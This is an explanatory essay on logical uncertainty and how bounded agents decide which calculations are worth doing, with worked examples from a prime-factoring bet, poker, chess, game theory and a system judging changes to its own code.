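| Most divisions before answering | Chance of a correct answer | Average cost | Average earnings after costs |
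|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | $0 | $6.00 |
| 4 | 0.88 | $1.77 | $7.03 |
| 6 | 0.96 | $2.47 | $7.13 |
| 8 | 1 | $3.10 | $6.90 |

The best limit is six divisions. After six failures, only 2 of the remaining 32 pairs would make "no" correct, and a seventh division would be worth about 31 cents, less than the 50 cents it costs. All six divisions fail for 8051, so the reasoner pays $3, says yes and wins $10. Guessing yes at the start would have saved the $3, but the reasoner couldn't have known that beforehand.

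An agent that values computation one step at a time can make serious mistakes. When the engineer's ball has to pass 10,000 levers, learning which way it turned at the first may leave the credence in "left" at 0.6. An engineer who looks only one step ahead would therefore never start, even if tracing the whole path cost 10 cents and was worth $4. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) bases a learning algorithm on the observation that the true value of a computation lies between its value when looking one step ahead and the value of knowing everything. For the bet on 8051, those limits are 80 cents and $4 before costs.

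Halpern and Pass give an example in which the usual formula for the value of information fails. A player gets 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100, so a blind guess is worth 1. An informant who will answer seven yes-or-no questions is worth another 99, because seven questions are enough to find the number. Suppose instead that the informant sends the product of two large primes and reveals the number only if the player factors the product. The informant is still worth 99 to a logically omniscient player, but about nothing to a player for whom factoring takes too much computation.

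Time-consuming search doesn't always involve logical uncertainty. In another example, a safe containing a secret worth $1,000,000 has a combination of 40 binary digits. The agent has time for about a million attempts. Learning the first 20 digits raises the expected winnings from about 95 cents to the full million, although it reveals nothing about the secret. The combination is an ordinary unknown fact, and standard decision theory gets the right answer if the modeller lists each attempt at the lock as an act that takes time.

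### A hand of poker

In Texas hold 'em, each player has two private cards and everyone shares five more. Suppose all five are on the table and a player holds the highest straight those cards allow. Three of the shared cards are hearts, the player has no hearts, and no two shared cards have the same rank. Under the rules, only an opponent with two hearts can win.

The player can see seven cards, so the opponent has one of the 990 pairs possible from the other 45 cards. Not knowing which pair it is counts as environmental uncertainty. How many of those pairs beat a straight is a logical question, since the rules and the visible cards determine the answer. The ten unseen hearts make 45 pairs that give the opponent a flush, so the player's chance of losing is 45/990, or about 4.5%. If the opponent then raises, and does so with 80% of flushes and 10% of other hands, the chance of losing rises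 by Bayes' rule to 36/(36 + 94.5), or about 28%.

A beginner who hasn't counted the pairs is logically uncertain, but can count them. Earlier in the hand, when two shared cards are still to come, there are about 1.07 million combinations of the opponent's cards and the remaining shared cards. Nobody at the table can check them all, but a computer can do so quickly, or get a good estimate by dealing a few thousand at random, so ordinary Bayesian tools are enough for this part of poker.

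### The best move in chess

Chess players can see the whole position, so any uncertainty about the best move is logical, although real players may also be unsure how good their opponent is. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter on the limits of ideal decision theory, cites Ernst Zermelo's 1913 proof that either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. Two ideal Bayesian agents who cared only about winning would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move.

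Suppose a chess player thinks a quiet move has a 0.6 chance of winning and a sacrifice has a 0.5 chance. The player expects that ten minutes spent analyzing the sacrifice would change its estimate to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. The player would then choose the better move and win with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, a gain of 0.1. Ten minutes on the quiet move might change its estimate to 0.65 or 0.55, which gains nothing because the quiet move would stay ahead of the sacrifice either way. So the player should spend the time on the sacrifice, even though it currently looks worse.

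Choosing well what to calculate can make up for calculating much more slowly. In their 1997 match, IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and Garry Kasparov reportedly examined about three, yet Kasparov lost by only 3.5 games to 2.5.

The calculation for the sacrifice is ordinary Bayesian decision theory, but the 0.8 and 0.2 are credences about what the player's own analysis will find. An experienced player can base them on hundreds of earlier sacrifices, which makes them about as reliable as the statistician's estimates from simulated cases. For a sacrifice unlike any the player has seen, the player can still apply Bayes' rule to such numbers, but the rule does not supply them.

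### Predicting a program one has read

Now suppose the opponent is a chess program, and the player has its code and an equally fast computer. The program runs for one minute per move, and the player has 30 legal moves. The code and the position determine how the program would reply to each move, so the player's uncertainty about the replies is entirely logical.

With half an hour, the player can run the program on all 30 resulting positions. If there are only five minutes, the player has to choose five moves to test and form some credence about the replies to the other 25. Following every line for one more exchange could take 900 runs, or 15 hours.

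If the program has accepted 70% of the pawns that opponents offered it in past games, then 70% is a reasonable starting credence that it will accept the next one. This estimate relies only on the program's past behavior and ignores everything its known code could reveal about the present position. It works well when the position resembles earlier ones.

Prediction gets harder if the opponent also has the player's code. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's program in full, neither run finishes, because each contains the other. If both use the same program, their choices also depend on a shared computation, and a causal graph needs a node for that computation to represent the dependence.

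Even players who know each other's procedures may have no stable way to play when thinking lowers their payoffs. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) shows this with rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but a player also loses 1 for using a fixed move and 2 for choosing at random. Against an opponent who plays at random, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice and has a smaller penalty, so neither player should randomise. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one fails to win and would do better to switch. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone). If randomising carries no penalty, an equilibrium exists again.

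### Judging a change to oneself

A program may also have to predict the program that would replace it, a case Soares and Fallenstein raised in the 2015 report that introduced the black box. A system that is considering a change to its own code can read the new version in full, but to judge the change it still has to predict how that version would behave. According to MIRI's summary, Soares and Fallenstein thought a better theory of logical uncertainty was necessary for building highly reliable artificial reasoners. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, their wider research agenda, has a separate section on "Vingean reflection", the problem of how a system can trust a successor that reasons better than it does.

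The old system can't run its successor on every situation, because most of those situations haven't arisen yet. More fundamentally, it is unlikely to be able to predict every decision of a successor that reasons better than it does. Someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play just as well by making those moves. Likewise, a system that could predict all its successor's decisions in time to act on them would have little need for a successor.

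Ordinary statistical testing can partly establish that the new version is reliable. If it makes no mistakes in 10,000 randomly chosen test cases, a statistician can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to about 300 mistakes in a million later decisions, and the bound holds only if the later cases resemble the tests. A proof is better for some properties. For example, it may be possible to prove that the new code never makes a payment without a certain check, whatever else it does.

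The argument shows that such a system needs some way to estimate what an unrun program will do. It is weaker evidence that the system needs a general theory of logical probability, since programmers routinely replace software by testing the new version and keeping the old one as a backup. But a faulty change to a system's own judgement might also damage its ability to notice the fault, which would make the backup less useful.

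### Choosing procedures instead

A different response is that bounded agents should choose good procedures and need no credences about their own calculations. Someone could try the procedure in each row of the 8051 table on thousands of products of random primes and adopt the one that earns the most. An agent that then tests up to six primes before saying yes doesn't need to assign probability 0.6 to any claim about 8051. That number is only the success rate of always saying yes when the product ends in 1.

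Halpern and Pass (2014) present this view in its purest form. An agent chooses a program to handle every possible input, and its payoff depends on both the program's output and its complexity, such as its running time. In their opening example, the agent receives a random odd number and gets $2 for saying correctly whether it is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for giving up. Under traditional game theory, the agent should work out the answer however long the number is. If computation reduces the payoff, the agent should give up on long numbers. Finding the best program doesn't reduce the payoff, because the model assumes the agent already knows how all the programs behave. Halpern and Pass consider this assumption appropriate when players have enough experience with the programs.

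This approach has been used to explain why people give too much weight to early evidence. Suppose an agent has to guess a hidden bit from a series of signals, each correct with probability 0.7. It earns 1 point for a correct guess and loses 0.02 points for each signal it reads. Reading three signals and going with the majority earns 0.724 points on average, reading five earns 0.737, and reading seven earns 0.734. Among procedures that read a fixed number of signals, the best one reads five and ignores any later signals, which may look like stubbornness to an outsider.

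*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) also reviews models that limit an agent's memory instead of penalizing computation. The agent is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as signals arrive. In a slowly changing world, the payoff of one family of simple automata approaches the best possible as the number of states grows. These automata also reproduce how people behaved in a series of experiments. Such a machine can choose well without representing probabilities for the results of calculations.

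Davis makes a related argument in *Rational representations of uncertainty* about psychology, where researchers often assume that people approximate the ideal Bayesian answer. Davis points out that simpler rules sometimes do better with the same resources, and that people can also change how they represent the problem. Suppose someone watches a shopper walk through a mall and wants to predict the next step. A detailed model represents the shopper as having a hidden goal and usually taking the shortest path towards it. A simpler model leaves out the goal and records how likely each step is after the steps before it. The simpler model requires no inference about hidden variables, but it has to be learned again for each setting, whereas knowing that the shopper likes hamburgers helps to predict what they will do in both a grocery store and an airport.

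### Do the credences come back?

An agent that wants to compare procedures needs some idea of what they will output. Halpern and colleagues show that this is a problem when the agent has already seen the number it must classify as prime or composite. One of the best programs is then an extremely short one that just prints the correct answer, either "prime" or "not prime", and stops. The agent doesn't know which of the two programs to choose, and choosing between them is the same as answering the original question.

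One solution is to suppose that the agent chooses a program before seeing the number. The other is to give the agent a probability distribution over states of the world, including states in which a composite number is prime or a slow program finishes early. Halpern and Pass (2011) take the second approach, writing that the agent "must have beliefs" about a program's running time and the quality of its output. These states are like Hacking's personally possible worlds, so the framework now includes credences about calculations as well as a choice of procedures. It can also be used to value learning an algorithm. If a correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, an agent that would otherwise pass gains 9 by learning of a fast and reliable test for primes.

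This reply has little force for tasks that recur, because anyone who has tried a procedure on thousands of products knows how often it succeeds and needs only ordinary statistics to compare it with others. It has more force for the chess player with 25 untested moves, or a system considering new code for itself. A defender of procedures could say that the player's method of ranking untested moves is itself a procedure with a track record. Even if that is true, the player is using the method's output as a credence, because the player relies on it to judge which move is more promising and how much more promising it needs to be to justify a minute of computing time.

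### Thinking about how long to think

The estimates needed to compare procedures also take computation, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge in both papers. If an agent has to calculate whether a calculation is worthwhile, it might first need to calculate whether that first check is worthwhile, and so on. Even the first check is often too hard to do exactly. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) proves that computing the value of perfect information is NP-complete, even for agents that remember everything they have observed and done.

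This regress does little harm in the bet on 8051. The best rule, which is to stop after at most six divisions, earns $7.13 on average, while the crude rule "keep going until the answer is certain" earns $6.90. Finding the best rule is therefore worth at most 23 cents, and a reasoner who spent 50 cents' worth of effort on finding it would lose money. Adding more levels of reasoning, such as deciding whether to look for the best rule, can't raise the total gain above 23 cents.

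The agent needs some reason to think that its crude rule is nearly as good as the best one. Sometimes a simple limit is enough. For example, the agent needs no further analysis to see that it shouldn't spend $5 on a calculation that can improve a bet by at most $4. Otherwise it can do the analysis in advance. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* recommends studying past problem-solving while there is time, giving more attention to the kinds of problem the agent expects to meet. *Learning to Select Computations* trains a rule for choosing calculations, since finding the best choice each time is intractable. Halpern and Pass suggest giving the agent a few programs that it understands and the option of "thinking", which may produce new programs or better estimates of the existing ones. The agent can stop thinking and act at any time.

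All these remedies end with a step that the agent takes without first working out whether it is worthwhile, and the procedures view is right about that step. An agent can estimate the value of some calculations before doing them, but it can't do this for every calculation.

The regress is more dangerous when a crude rule could do great harm. Suppose a system accepts any change to its own code that passes 10,000 tests. If a single undetected fault could do more harm than all the changes together would do good, using this rule may lead to an enormous loss, and the system can't dismiss further thought on the grounds that only 23 cents are at stake. It would have to estimate how likely such a fault is in a program that has never run outside the tests.
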